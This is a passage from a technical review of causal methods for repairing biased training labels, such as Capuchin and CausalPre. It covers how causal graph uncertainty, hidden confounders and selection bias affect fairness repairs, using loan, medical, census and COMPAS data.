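They conclude that discrimination in the data and in the classifier are independent. This is too strong, since the gap hardly changed in two of the four datasets. The results do show that the gap in the labels does not determine the gap in the predictions, which can be larger or smaller. A classifier with a small gap can also be inaccurate. In another of their experiments on the German credit data, a classifier approved every applicant, which left no gap but was wrong for the 30% whom the records showed as refused.

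Recent theory suggests that group size also matters. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) studies gradient descent, which adjusts a model in many small steps. When one group is much larger, training can first produce a model that fits the majority and neglects features that matter only for the minority. The paper derives a minimum amount of further training needed to correct this. A label repair that mostly changes the records of a small group might therefore have little effect on a model whose training stops early.

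In a theoretical analysis of automated scoring for students still learning English, *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) finds the same pattern of errors. It defines bias amplification as the gap in predictions minus the gap in labels, which is the same quantity as the error bias. When a training set contains few English learners, the analysis predicts that too many of them will receive wrongly low scores and too many other students will receive wrongly high ones.

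Some papers, such as *CausalPre*, still assume a "reasonable" classifier that closely follows its training data. *Context-Adaptive Thresholding for Conditionally Representative Monitoring and Classification* (2026) instead requires predictions to have the same distribution as the labels within each class of a chosen variable, which it calls representative fairness. The paper warns that this can copy historical bias from the labels into the classifier, but when the labels have been repaired, the classifier is meant to reproduce their distribution. Preserving path-specific effects would require a separate class for every combination of the sensitive attribute and the decision's other causes.

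*FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026), which generates fairer synthetic records, recommends combining such data with audits and changes to the classifier. It warns that a model trained on debiased data may appear fair while operating in a biased world.

Even if a classifier follows its training labels perfectly, the fairness guarantee applies only to the label that was repaired. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy for Fair and Private Data Generation* (2025) points out that data made fair for predicting loans carry no guarantee for predicting income. PSE-DR changes only the table for the loan decision, so anyone who used the bank's repaired records to predict applicants' incomes would still find the full racial difference in those incomes.

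## Patient records: when the causal graph is uncertain

Every step of label repair depends on the causal graph. It determines which attributes lie on a path from the sensitive attribute to the label, how to compute each effect, and therefore which labels change. Zhang and colleagues assume that an algorithm can infer the correct graph from the records, and call such algorithms "quite successful". A study of heart-failure patients gives less reason for confidence in them.

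*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) applies four causal discovery algorithms to the records of 299 patients. The 13 variables include gender, age, smoking, diabetes, several blood values, ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat) and death. Gender is the sensitive attribute and death is the outcome. Nobody would repair a record of a death, so the study tests only how well one can measure gender's effects on the outcome.

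The researchers worked with a medical expert to draw a reference graph that links 27 pairs of variables. They then counted how many of these links each algorithm found, ignoring the direction of the arrows.

| Algorithm | Links found | Of these, in the expert's graph | Expert's links missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 11 | 7 | 20 |
| FCI | 11 | 7 | 20 |
| GES | 7 | 6 | 21 |
| ICA-LiNGAM | 13 | 10 | 17 |

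PC, which Zhang and colleagues used, relies on tests of independence, and FCI extends it to allow for hidden common causes. GES searches for the graph with the best score for fit, and ICA-LiNGAM assumes linear relationships with noise that does not follow a bell curve. The algorithms made 20 to 24 errors, counting both missed and extra links. A graph with no links would have had 27. The reference graph is itself uncertain, since it comes from one expert and the medical literature and contains cycles, which a causal graph cannot have.

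Nagesh and colleagues computed path-specific effects for only two of the graphs, the expert's and FCI's. The direct effect of gender on death was −6.9 percentage points with the expert's graph and +3.2 with FCI's. The indirect effect also changed sign, from −4.5 to +5.0. These reversals could be noise, because the standard deviations with the expert's graph were above 39 points.

The two graphs also disagree about the role of almost every variable. In the expert's graph, most variables are mediators, meaning that gender influences them and they influence death. In FCI's graph, ejection fraction is the only mediator, and the study reclassifies all the others as confounders, which gender does not influence. This disagreement matters more for label repair than the uncertain signs, because no causal path from the sensitive attribute passes through a variable it does not influence. The repair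 would therefore ignore such a variable even if the user had put it on the redlining list.

### How PC finds arrows

The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the link between any two that a test finds independent. In the loan example, postcode and income are correlated among all applicants but independent within each race, so PC removes the link between them and records that it had to hold race fixed.

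PC then looks for colliders, variables with arrows coming in from two others that have no link between them. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) explains that the data can reveal these arrows because colliders leave a distinctive pattern of independence. Postcode and income are independent within each race if we ignore the loan. But among approved applicants of the same race, those with a bad postcode are more likely to have a high income, since something else must have got them the loan. PC therefore points both arrows into the loan. The arrow between race and the loan must then run from race, because the reverse would create either a cycle or a second collider.

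The tests cannot determine the other two arrows. Three graphs fit the loan data equally well:

- Race influences both postcode and income.
- Postcode influences race, which influences income.
- Income influences race, which influences postcode.

More data would not distinguish the three graphs, because they all imply the same independences, but they imply different effects. In the second graph, no path leads from race through postcode to the loan, so the redlining effect of ten percentage points is treated as a spurious association and the repair leaves it in the labels.

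Ordering the variables in time solves this problem. If nothing recorded later can influence race, only the first graph remains. Zhang and colleagues used tiers for this purpose in both of their census datasets.

Time order cannot settle the direction of an arrow between variables in the same tier. Suppose there is also an arrow between postcode and income. Every pair of the four variables is then linked, and 24 graphs fit the data. Putting race first and the loan last leaves two. If postcode influences income, the redlining effect is identifiable. If income influences postcode, the effect is not identifiable, because income leads to the loan both directly and through postcode, which makes it a recanting witness. The doubtful arrow from marital status to education in the Adult graph also lies within a single tier.

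PC's mistakes also depend on the number of records. Zhang and colleagues kept a link if the test was significant at the 0.01 level. With the 48,842 records of Adult, a correlation of about 0.012 is significant at that level, but with 299 patients the correlation must be about 0.15. The same rule therefore keeps trivial links in a large dataset and misses important ones in a small one. Chikahara adds that a graph with many variables requires many tests, so their errors accumulate.

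### Different graphs for the Adult records

Even with tens of thousands of records, the algorithms produce different graphs. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira et al., 2026) ran PC, FCI and GES on the Adult dataset. PC found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths, including some through marital status and working hours. GES found a direct path from sex to income but no path from race. Of the four attributes examined (race, sex, age and marital status), only marital status had a fully directed path to income in FCI's graph.

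A developer who relied on GES would conclude that race had no effect on income, and a repair for race would leave the labels unchanged. Zanna and colleagues warn against this conclusion. A missing path means only that one algorithm did not find it among the recorded variables.

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) measured how much this uncertainty affects an audit. They drew ten random samples from the Adult dataset, ran a discovery algorithm on each and listed all 470 graphs that fitted the results. They used these graphs to test three classifiers that did not receive sex as an input. The tests suggested no discrimination, but with high uncertainty. When the researchers ruled out arrows from later attributes into sex, race, age and native country, and any links among those four, the same kinds of classifier appeared, with high confidence,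 to be unfair to women.

The time order changed the conclusion, but it also increased the graphs' disagreement about individual arrows from 0.50 to 0.67, on a scale from 0 (complete agreement) to 1 (maximum uncertainty). Valério and colleagues explain that the algorithm had assigned high confidence to some unrealistic arrows, and that its confidence fell once it had to choose among plausible ones.

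### Grouping variables instead of ordering them

Plečko and Bareinboim avoid many of these choices with their standard fairness model. The user sorts all variables other than the sensitive attribute and the outcome into mediators, which the sensitive attribute may influence, and confounders, which it does not. Confounders may influence mediators, both groups may influence the outcome, and the sensitive attribute may share hidden causes with the confounders. The arrows inside each group can run in any direction.

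In the loan example, postcode and income are both mediators, so the user does not need to know which influences the other. The direct effect is still 0.10 and the indirect effect is 0.18. However, the model cannot separate the indirect effect into the impermissible 0.10 through postcode and the permissible 0.08 through income. A repair that limited the whole indirect effect would also remove justified differences, and one that left it unchanged would leave redlining in place. The user could split the mediators into two groups, but would then need to know the arrows between those groups, including the one between postcode and income.

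Sorting variables into confounders and mediators is also a causal assumption. Plečko and Bareinboim give postcode as an example of a confounder, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat it as a mediator. If postcode is a confounder, the indirect effect in the loan example falls to 0.08 and the other 0.10 becomes spurious. Both versions assume there are no hidden common causes, such as one that affects both a mediator and the outcome.

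### Predicting four diseases

Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A Pipeline for Enabling Path-Specific Causal Fairness in Observational Health Data*, apply the standard fairness model to records with hundreds of variables, for which nobody could draw a full graph. Their mediators include the clinical record (diagnoses, medicines, test results and so on), and their confounders are other demographic data and the frequency of a patient's visits. The data come from a hospital system with about 5.3 million patients and from Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, with 25 million.

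For each disease, they selected patients at risk and trained a model to predict who would receive the diagnosis. The table gives the effects in percentage points, first in the recorded diagnoses and then in the model's predictions. A positive direct effect means more diagnoses for men or for black patients.

| Disease and groups compared | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, men and women | 0.3 → 7.3 | 0.8 → 15.3 | −0.1 → −0.5 |
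| Lupus, men and women | −0.2 → −3.8 | 0.0 → −1.2 | 0.0 → −0.2 |
| Type 2 diabetes, black and white patients | 1.4 → 3.3 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 0.2 → 0.3 |
| Schizophrenia, black and white patients | 1.8 → 12.0 | 1.7 → 1.5 | −1.6 → −6.9 |

With a threshold τ of five points, all four sets of labels would pass, so a repair would change nothing. Yet the predictions for three of the four diseases have at least one effect above the threshold. Part of the increase probably comes from the cut-off that turns a predicted risk into a yes or no. Kashyap and colleagues chose it to balance missed cases against false alarms. For a rare disease, this means flagging many more patients than will receive the diagnosis, which can also widen the differences between groups.

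None of the several remedies tried worked best for every disease. For heart attacks, one method removed the direct effect with almost no loss of accuracy but left an indirect effect of about 11 points. Dropping the features that differed most between men and women reduced the indirect effect to 2.7 points, but the probability that the model ranked a patient who would have a heart attack above one who would not fell from 0.81 to 0.70. Such a loss is unsurprising, because the indirect effect can include both real differences in men's and women's heart disease and doctors' failure to recognise women's symptoms, and the grouping does not separate them.

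Treating visits as a confounder is also questionable. Kashyap and colleagues use them as a stand-in for unrecorded social conditions, including access to healthcare and trust in it. If black patients visit less often because doctors have treated them badly, race influences visits, which makes visits a mediator. Part of the effect counted as spurious for schizophrenia would then be an effect of race.

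### A hidden cause of the mediator and the label

Suppose a surgeon decides which heart patients to operate on. Half the men and half the women have severe symptoms. The surgeon approves surgery for 70% of patients with severe symptoms and 20% of the others, and ignores everything else. Before patients reach the surgeon, other doctors order scans for 90% of the men with severe symptoms and 60% of the other men, but for only 40% of the women with severe symptoms and 10% of the other women. The records contain sex, scans and approvals, but not symptoms.

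| | Men, scan | Men, no scan | Women, scan | Women, no scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men or women | 75% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Severe symptoms (not recorded) | 60% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Surgery approved | 50% | 30% | 60% | 40% |

The surgeon approves 45% of each sex and does not discriminate. But women needed worse symptoms to get a scan, so they are sicker than men with the same scan status. In the records, the surgeon therefore appears to favour women by ten percentage points in both rows of the comparison. The formula for the direct effect implies that men would gain ten percentage points if the surgeon treated them as women, so the discovery algorithm PSE-DD reports direct discrimination against men.

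If scans are permissible, the original data contain no discrimination, but the repair at τ = 0.05 introduces it. In a dataset with equal numbers of men and women, the repair raises men's approval rate to 45.9% and lowers women's to 43.5%. The rate drops most for women who had a scan, from 60% to 54.6%, although they are the sickest group.

The same hidden cause can also conceal real discrimination. Suppose the surgeon does favour men, adding ten percentage points to every man's chance of approval. Men's approval rates become 60% with a scan and 40% without, the same as women's. The measured direct effect is zero, and the whole ten-point gap between men and women appears to come from scans. If scans are permissible, the repair changes no labels.

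### Selection into the records

In the example, if the hospital keeps records only of patients who had a scan, the recorded approval rates are 50% for men and 60% for women, even though the unbiased surgeon approves the same share of each sex. No calculation on these records alone can reveal the error, because the comparison needs the patients who are missing.

Medical data often have selection bias. Kashyap and colleagues note that records exist only for people who use healthcare. Their heart-attack data include only patients with earlier ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart receives too little blood. If doctors diagnose that disease later in women, the women in the data will be sicker than the men. Selection bias can also cause errors in causal discovery, and Valério and colleagues list its absence as an assumption of the algorithm they used. Lending data have a similar problem if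 some people never apply because they expect to be refused.

### How strong a hidden cause must be

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change a conclusion. If the cause adds the same amount to everyone's chance of the outcome, the error in the direct effect is that amount times the difference in how common the cause is between otherwise similar members of the two groups. In the surgery example, severe symptoms add 50 percentage points and are 20 points more common among women than among men with the same scan status, which gives the ten-point error.

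In the original repair experiments, the direct effect of sex on having a high-level occupation was 0.220 in the Dutch census. By this rule, a hidden qualification that raises the chance of such an occupation by 50 percentage points would bring the true effect down to the 0.05 threshold only if it were 34 points more common among men than among women with the same recorded attributes, which would be a very large difference. The direct effect in Adult was only 0.025, so a much weaker hidden cause could hide a true effect above the threshold. A cause that raises the chance of the favorable outcome by 25 points would be enough if it were a little over 10 points more common among women. The finding of direct discrimination in the Dutch data is therefore much more secure than the finding of none in Adult.

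*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* reports a similarly robust finding. In a test case with an impermissible direct arrow from sex, the estimated effect was 0.204. Its lower bound was at least 0.172 for every strength of hidden confounding in the paper's analysis, far above the threshold of 0.05.

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) derives bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects. The user sets a parameter Γ, which is 1 if there are no hidden common causes. With Γ = 2 and two groups of equal size, a hidden characteristic can be up to a third more or less common in a group than among comparable people overall. The more the bounds widen as Γ rises, the less one can trust an estimate that ignores hidden causes.

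They also trained classifiers to keep the bounds close to zero. In simulated data with a hidden cause of both the sensitive attribute and the outcome, the results were:

| Classifier | Bounds on direct effect | Bounds on indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Constraint that ignores hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Constraint on the bounds | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

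The ordinary constraint removed most of the indirect effect but left a direct effect around the usual threshold, and its results varied more between runs. The method covers hidden causes that the sensitive attribute shares with the outcome, the mediators or the confounders, but not those shared only by a mediator and the outcome, such as the symptoms in the surgery example.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) also allow for such causes in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, and the ranges they find are often wide. They studied COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. For defendants over 30, the direct effect of being under 30 instead could raise the chance of a high score by anywhere from 3 to 45 percentage points. The indirect effect of being male could be anywhere from −2 to 17 points.

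For race, the graph mattered more than the hidden causes. Black defendants were 25 points more likely than others to receive a high score. The graph built from FCI and the researchers' background knowledge had no causal path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects were exactly zero and the whole gap was spurious. Plečko and Bareinboim draw a graph for the same court data in which race can influence the score both directly and through earlier offences. A label repair based on the first graph would leave the entire gap in place, while one based on the second could remove part of it. Rho and colleagues themselves argue that the spurious effect should count as unfair here.

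### Repairing labels under several graphs

A developer who cannot choose between graphs could compute the effects under each one. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* describes recent work of this kind, some of which gives more weight to graphs that fit the data better. This weighting cannot help choose between the three graphs in the loan example, because they fit the data equally well.

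The repair program could also include the limits from several candidate graphs at once. As long as each effect is identifiable under its graph, the problem remains a quadratic program that always has a solution. In the loan example, the repair would limit the effect through postcode even if only one candidate graph contained that path. However, it may change labels to remove an effect that does not exist, and it does not protect against a hidden cause that all the graphs omit.

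Zanna and colleagues propose recording whether each finding is stable across plausible graphs, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved. They add that uncertainty about serious discrimination can justify precaution. For label repair, however, the cautious choice is not always clear. If the surgeon was fair, repairing the labels would take operations away from women, and a developer who had only the surgeon's records could not tell whether the surgeon was fair.

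## Repairing records without a full causal graph

People often agree on which attributes a bank may use before they agree on a causal graph. In *Interventional Fairness*, Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) built a repair system called Capuchin for this situation. The user only has to list the admissible attributes, through which the sensitive attribute may legitimately influence the decision, and all others count as inadmissible. Capuchin then adds and removes records until the label depends only on the admissible attributes. Islam and colleagues later tested Capuchin alongside label repair, and they say that a main difference between the two is that Capuchin doesn't need a causal graph.

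### Justifiable fairness

Let K be any set of attributes that includes all the admissible ones, and k a combination of their values. A classifier is justifiably fair if

P(ŷ | do(s+), do(k)) = P(ŷ | do(s−), do(k))

for every such K and k. In other words, once somebody fixes the admissible attributes by force, and perhaps others too, changing the sensitive attribute must not affect the prediction. The longer version of the paper, *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), proves that this holds if every causal path from the sensitive attribute to the prediction passes through an admissible attribute. The converse also holds, unless effects happen to cancel exactly.

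Kilbertus and colleagues use resolving variables to apply the same test to paths, so Capuchin has the same strict default. If income is the only admissible attribute in the loan example, the direct path and the path through postcode both violate the rule. If no attribute were listed as admissible, Berkeley's 1973 admissions would also violate it.

### A condition that the records can test

The graph is unnecessary because of a simple sufficient condition: the label must be independent of the sensitive and inadmissible attributes, given the admissible ones. For the loan this means

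P(y | s, r, i) = P(y | i).

Applicants with the same income must have the same approval rate, whatever their race and postcode. Anyone can check this by comparing rates in the records. The original bank fails this check because its approval rates for high-income applicants range from 50% to 80%.

A classifier that follows such labels uses only income. An intervention that holds income constant therefore also holds the prediction constant, regardless of which arrows connect race, postcode and income.

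Opposite effects cannot cancel here, because the condition applies to every combination of attributes. Salimi and colleagues describe a college that selects applicants by their hobbies. Department A admits 80% of men and 20% of women, department B admits 20% of men and 80% of women, and the college as a whole admits 32% of each. The discrimination doesn't show in the overall rates, but the condition fails in both departments.

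However, the condition is stricter than justifiable fairness, so a fair process can violate it. In a second college, both departments admit people on qualifications alone, and half of each sex is qualified. Most of the qualified women apply to A. The published rates imply that only 10% of the men apply to A and that all of these men are qualified. Department A therefore admits 80% of its female applicants and 100% of its male applicants, while B admits 20% of its female applicants and 44% of its male applicants.

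Salimi and colleagues count this college as fair. But if department is the only admissible attribute, the records fail the test, because women have lower admission rates in both departments. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and a repair gives everyone in a department its average rate. About 60% of women and 40% of men would then get in, instead of 50% of each. The user can prevent this by listing qualifications as admissible, but only if the records contain them. Unrecorded symptoms caused the same error in the example of the fair surgeon.

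### Repairing eight records

Salimi and colleagues illustrate the repair with a table of abstract letters. If we apply their example to loans, income is admissible and postcode is not.

| Income | Postcode | Decision | Number of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Good | Refused | 3 |
| Low | Good | Approved | 2 |
| Low | Bad | Refused | 2 |
| High | Bad | Approved | 1 |

Among low-income applicants, the bank approved 40% of those with a good postcode and none of those with a bad one.

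Database theory has a similar condition called a multivalued dependency, which requires that, at each income, every postcode appear with every decision in the table. The only missing combination here is a low-income applicant with a bad postcode and an approval. Adding that row or deleting the refusals with a bad postcode would satisfy the dependency. But the dependency ignores how often each row occurs. Salimi and colleagues explain that it matches independence only when all rows are equally common.

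They therefore number the duplicates. The three refusals with a good postcode become copies 1, 2 and 3, and each numbered postcode must appear with both decisions. A maximum satisfiability solver, or MaxSAT solver, then looks for the cheapest repair:

1. List the rows that the repaired table could contain, 11 in this case, and give each a variable that is true if the table includes it.
2. Add hard rules that enforce the dependency. For example, a table with "good, copy 1, approved" and "bad, copy 1, refused" must also contain "good, copy 1, refused".
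3. Add soft rules that ask the solver to keep every original row and add no others.
4. Find the table that obeys all the hard rules and breaks as few soft ones as possible.

The published solution makes three changes. It deletes one refusal from each postcode and adds an approval with a bad postcode, so that half of the low-income applicants get a loan whatever their postcode. Deleting the two low-income approvals instead would take only two changes. Every low-income applicant left in the table would then be refused, which satisfies independence but would make a poor lending policy.

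The numbering also causes unnecessary changes. If every copy must appear with both decisions, approvals and refusals have to be equally common, unless only one of them occurs. Suppose the bank approved a third of low-income applicants in both postcodes. Approval would already be independent of postcode, but the solver would still change the table. The method therefore does not always find the smallest repair, although Salimi and colleagues state a theorem that it does.

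Their second method, matrix factorisation, avoids this problem. For each income, it arranges the counts in a matrix with a row for each postcode and a column for each decision. The low-income matrix has the rows (3, 2) and (2, 0). Independence holds exactly when the rows are proportional, so the method looks for a nearby matrix with proportional rows.

A simpler variant, independent coupling, sets each cell's count to its row total times its column total, divided by the number of records. Both postcodes then have an approval rate of 2/7, or 29%. The number of people with each postcode does not change, so this variant is in effect a label repair.

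### Why the cheapest repair is hard to find

Salimi and colleagues state that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The choices depend on one another, because keeping one row can require including a second, which may require a third. The 11 possible rows above allow 2,048 different tables, and each additional row doubles that number.

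The numbered problem is much easier with a yes-or-no label because each copy has only two possible rows. The number of hard rules can still grow with the square of the number of records that share the same admissible attributes. Capuchin reduces the work by repairing each combination of admissible attributes separately, which also allows the repairs to run in parallel on many processors.

### The experiments of 2019

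Salimi and colleagues tested Capuchin on the Adult census records, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They treated marital status as inadmissible and the other attributes, such as education, occupation and working hours, as admissible. They measured discrimination by comparing the odds of a favourable prediction for men and women with the same admissible attributes. An incomplete MaxSAT repair removed almost half of the discrimination and lowered accuracy by only 1%. The different repairs took 12 to 40 seconds.

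They also report a fault in the Adult data that affects the earlier label repair experiments. For married people, the income column gives household income, and the records contain more married men than married women. Some of the 17.5-point effect that Zhang and colleagues found through marital status may therefore come from how the census recorded income.

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to train a classifier on the admissible attributes alone. Capuchin's repairs reduced discrimination about as much and gave much higher accuracy. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that the higher accuracy came from enforcing the condition only approximately. After an exact repair, the other attributes add no information about the label, so they can't improve predictions. An exact repair is mainly useful to someone who has to publish the data with all its columns.

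A comparison of white and black defendants with similar criminal histories in the COMPAS court records gave odds ratios of 0.7 to 0.9 for actual reoffending but 0.3 to 0.5 for a high risk score, where 1 would mean no difference. Criminal history thus explained most of the racial difference in reoffending but much less of the difference in scores.

Capuchin also gave more accurate classifiers than the methods of Feldman and Calmon in most comparisons. On COMPAS, those two methods narrowed the overall gap between the races but widened it among people with the same number of convictions and similar charges. Leaving new applicants' data unaltered put both methods at a disadvantage in the comparison.

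### The loan records under both methods

In the original loan example, independent coupling gives every high-income applicant a 68% chance of approval and every low-income applicant 24%. This removes the direct effect of race and its effect through postcode. The racial gap falls from 0.28 to 0.088, which is slightly above the 0.08 that income produced before. High-income applicants are more often white and more often have a good postcode, so their average approval rate includes more of the bonuses for race and postcode, and a high income now adds 44 percentage points instead of 40.

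This repair changes at least 122 labels per 1,000 applicants, about twice as many as the rule that halved both bonuses. Capuchin has no threshold like τ that lets part of an effect remain. An incomplete repair leaves some discrimination, but the user cannot set the amount in advance, for example at five percentage points.

Capuchin also does not show that race and postcode each contributed ten points to the gap. In *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019) explain that they avoid path-specific effects because computing them requires very strong assumptions. In the earlier case of education and marriage, where a recanting witness made the effect unidentifiable, Capuchin could declare education inadmissible and repair the records without bounding the effect. However, an employer or regulator could not learn how much of a gap came from direct treatment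 and how much from a neutral criterion.

The two methods can disagree completely about a path that contains both an admissible and a redlining attribute. Suppose race affects income only through postcode, because good jobs are concentrated in good neighbourhoods. As before, 80% of white and 30% of black applicants have a good postcode. Incomes are high for 70% of people in good postcodes and 30% in bad ones. The bank looks only at income and approves 70% of high-income and 20% of low-income applicants.

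In this example, 62% of white and 42% of black applicants have a high income, and their approval rates are 51% and 41%. Capuchin does not change the records, since approval depends only on income, which is admissible. Zhang and colleagues would attribute the whole ten-point gap to redlining, because the path from race to approval runs through postcode and then income. To reduce the effect to τ = 0.05, their repair would have to cut the approval advantage of a high income from 50 points to 25.

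The verdict under Capuchin suits a user who objects to banks judging people by their postcode, while the other verdict suits one who objects to segregated housing affecting loans at all. A Capuchin user with the second objection would have to make income inadmissible, which would also disallow effects through income differences unrelated to housing.

Unlike the simplest form of label repair, Capuchin can also add invented applicants and delete real ones. In the small table, the published repair raises the share of bad postcodes among low-income applicants from 29% to 33%. Salimi and colleagues extend their guarantee to new data only if, among people with the same admissible attributes, the repair preserves the share with each combination of sensitive and inadmissible attributes. Independent coupling preserves these shares exactly, while their other two methods preserve them only approximately.

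### The "reasonable classifier" assumption

Capuchin's guarantee covers only what Salimi and colleagues call a reasonable classifier, one for which

P(ŷ+ | x) ≈ P′(y+ | x)

for every combination x of its inputs, where P′ describes the repaired records. This is almost the same as the assumption behind label repair, that predictions follow the labels. It asks only for approximate agreement, but sets no limit on the error. They defend it by pointing out that nobody could promise anything about a classifier that was free to ignore its training data.

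Most classifiers violate both versions by outputting the more likely label, but this does less harm after an exact Capuchin repair. If everyone with the same income has the same chance of approval, rounding those chances gives them all the same prediction. For the stricter bank from the Dutch census discussion, whose approval probabilities are all ten points lower, the repaired chances would be 58% for high-income applicants and 14% for the rest. A classifier would approve all high-income applicants and nobody else. The direct effect of the sensitive attribute on its predictions would be zero, compared with 0.28 after the label repair that stopped at τ. Rounding would still enlarge the permissible effect through income to 0.20.

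An incomplete repair loses this protection, so the higher accuracy of Capuchin's approximate repairs has a price that the condition itself does not reveal.

### CausalPre

*CausalPre*, posted in September 2025, keeps the goal of justifiable fairness but tries to preserve more of the original data. It adds a category for attributes unrelated to the sensitive one, which a classifier may also use. Its target distribution is

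P(all attributes except the label) · P(label | attributes that are neither sensitive nor inadmissible).

Only the second factor differs from the original data, so formally this is another label repair. The method infers the permitted relationships from the data without a causal graph, treating every permitted attribute as a possible cause of the label.

The first factor is hard to estimate because twenty attributes with ten values each have 10²⁰ possible combinations. The algorithm therefore divides the attributes into small overlapping groups whose members depend strongly on one another. It estimates the distribution within each group and connects the groups through their shared attributes. It places the label with the permitted attributes most closely related to it. Finding the best groups is again NP-hard, so the algorithm uses a quick approximate search.

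It then generates new values for every column, one group at a time. Although the target leaves the attributes unchanged, the finished records describe artificial people and lose any dependence that the groups don't capture.

On Census-KDD, which has 196,130 records and 28 attributes, the repair took less than two minutes. It reduced measured discrimination by 77% for logistic regression, 69% for a random forest and 59% for a neural network. The classifiers' ability to rank favourable cases above unfavourable ones fell by less than 0.7%. Capuchin's MaxSAT version did not finish on these data within eight hours. On 60 million artificial records, *CausalPre* handled 70 attributes, while Capuchin's matrix factorisation ran out of memory at 20.

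These results are also relevant to the reasonable-classifier assumption. Between 23% and 41% of the measured discrimination remained, even though the target distribution contains no forbidden influence. Some of this may be sampling noise, but the paper's explanation is that more powerful models pick up more of the correlations left in the data, including accidental ones.

A variant called CausalPre+ mixes the fair distribution with the original one in proportions the user chooses. On Adult and Census-KDD, predictions could still be discriminatory even when the fair distribution made up 99% of the mixture, so choosing a proportion cannot replace setting a threshold on the effect itself.

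### Imperfect attributes

Sorting attributes into admissible and inadmissible assumes that each one clearly belongs on one side and that the records contain everything relevant. The researchers behind CausalPre drop both assumptions in a March 2026 paper, *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026). They call a set of attributes imperfect if it has either of two defects:

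- **Ambiguity:** an attribute mixes legitimate and illegitimate information. A postcode reflects race, but it can also warn a lender that a town's only large factory is about to close.
- **Absence:** the records lack a relevant factor. A high test score from a student with few resources may be a sign of resilience, which nobody recorded.

Declaring the postcode or the test score inadmissible would remove the useful information too. The LatentPre method adds a hidden attribute to try to recover this information. The hidden attribute influences both the label and some of the inadmissible attributes but is independent of the sensitive attribute. In the loan example, it might represent the local economy.

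LatentPre divides the relevant inadmissible attributes into two groups and removes the direct links between the groups. It uses the two groups and the label as three separate indications of the hidden attribute's value. The algorithm estimates the probability of each hidden value for every person, uses these estimates to update the probability tables, and repeats both steps until the results converge. It then generates new records from the tables and deletes the hidden column.

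Zheng and colleagues simulated ambiguity by moving randomly chosen useful attributes to the inadmissible list, and absence by deleting them.

| Dataset | Ambiguity: fall in discrimination | Ambiguity: loss of predictive performance | Absence: fall in discrimination | Absence: loss of predictive performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80% | 0.2% | 75% | 0.4% |
| COMPAS | 46% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.3% |
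| Census-KDD | 77% | 4.2% | 83% | 2.6% |

They attribute the weaker results on COMPAS to the dataset's small size and the strong correlation between useful and sensitive information. The slowest repair, on Census-KDD with ambiguous attributes, took 43 minutes. Tests showed no significant dependence between the hidden attribute and sex or race.

That independence does not make the resulting classifier justifiably fair, because the classifier never sees the hidden attribute and has to infer it from the others. Suppose half of rich students and half of poor students are resilient, and that resilient students succeed at university while the rest fail. All rich students get high scores, but only resilient poor students do. Every poor student with a high score succeeds, compared with half of the rich ones. A reasonable classifier would learn to treat students with the same score differently because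 of their family's wealth, which justifiable fairness forbids.

Withholding family wealth from the classifier would make matters worse. With equal numbers of rich and poor students, two thirds of high scorers succeed and no low scorers do. A classifier that uses only the score and reproduces these rates would predict an average chance of success of 67% for rich students and 33% for poor students, even though both groups succeed equally often.

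The measure of discrimination used in the experiments would miss the first of these problems. It compares groups after matching people on their admissible attributes, but this example has none, so it compares the groups' overall averages. When the classifier is given family wealth, both groups have an average chance of 50%, and the measure shows no discrimination.

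## Recidivism and credit data: label repair against other methods

Most of the evidence on label repair so far comes from the researchers who invented it. Islam and colleagues provide an outside test, although one of them, Babak Salimi, also built Capuchin, one of the 13 methods they compare. They ran 18 variants of these methods on Adult and two smaller datasets, COMPAS and German credit. The COMPAS data describe 7,214 defendants. The favourable label, not reoffending within two years, applies to 49% of black defendants and 61% of the others. The German credit data describe 1,000 bank customers, of whom 65% of the women and 71% of the men are good credit risks.

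For label repair, the researchers set the threshold τ to 0.05, trained a logistic regression on the repaired data and measured the effects in its predictions. The table compares the results with an ordinary logistic regression, the KDD method (which limits only the direct effect) and Capuchin's MaxSAT version. Effects are sizes in percentage points and don't show which group benefits.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
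|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, no repair | 84% | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Adult, label repair | 82% | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Adult, KDD method | 81% | 3 | 9 | 13 |
| Adult, Capuchin | 81% | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| COMPAS, no repair | 68% | 13 | 14 | 27 |
| COMPAS, label repair | 59% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| COMPAS, KDD method | 64% | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| COMPAS, Capuchin | 62% | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| German credit, no repair | 77% | 4 | 8 | 13 |
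| German credit, label repair | 71% | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| German credit, KDD method | 74% | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| German credit, Capuchin | 68% | 1 | 8 | 9 |

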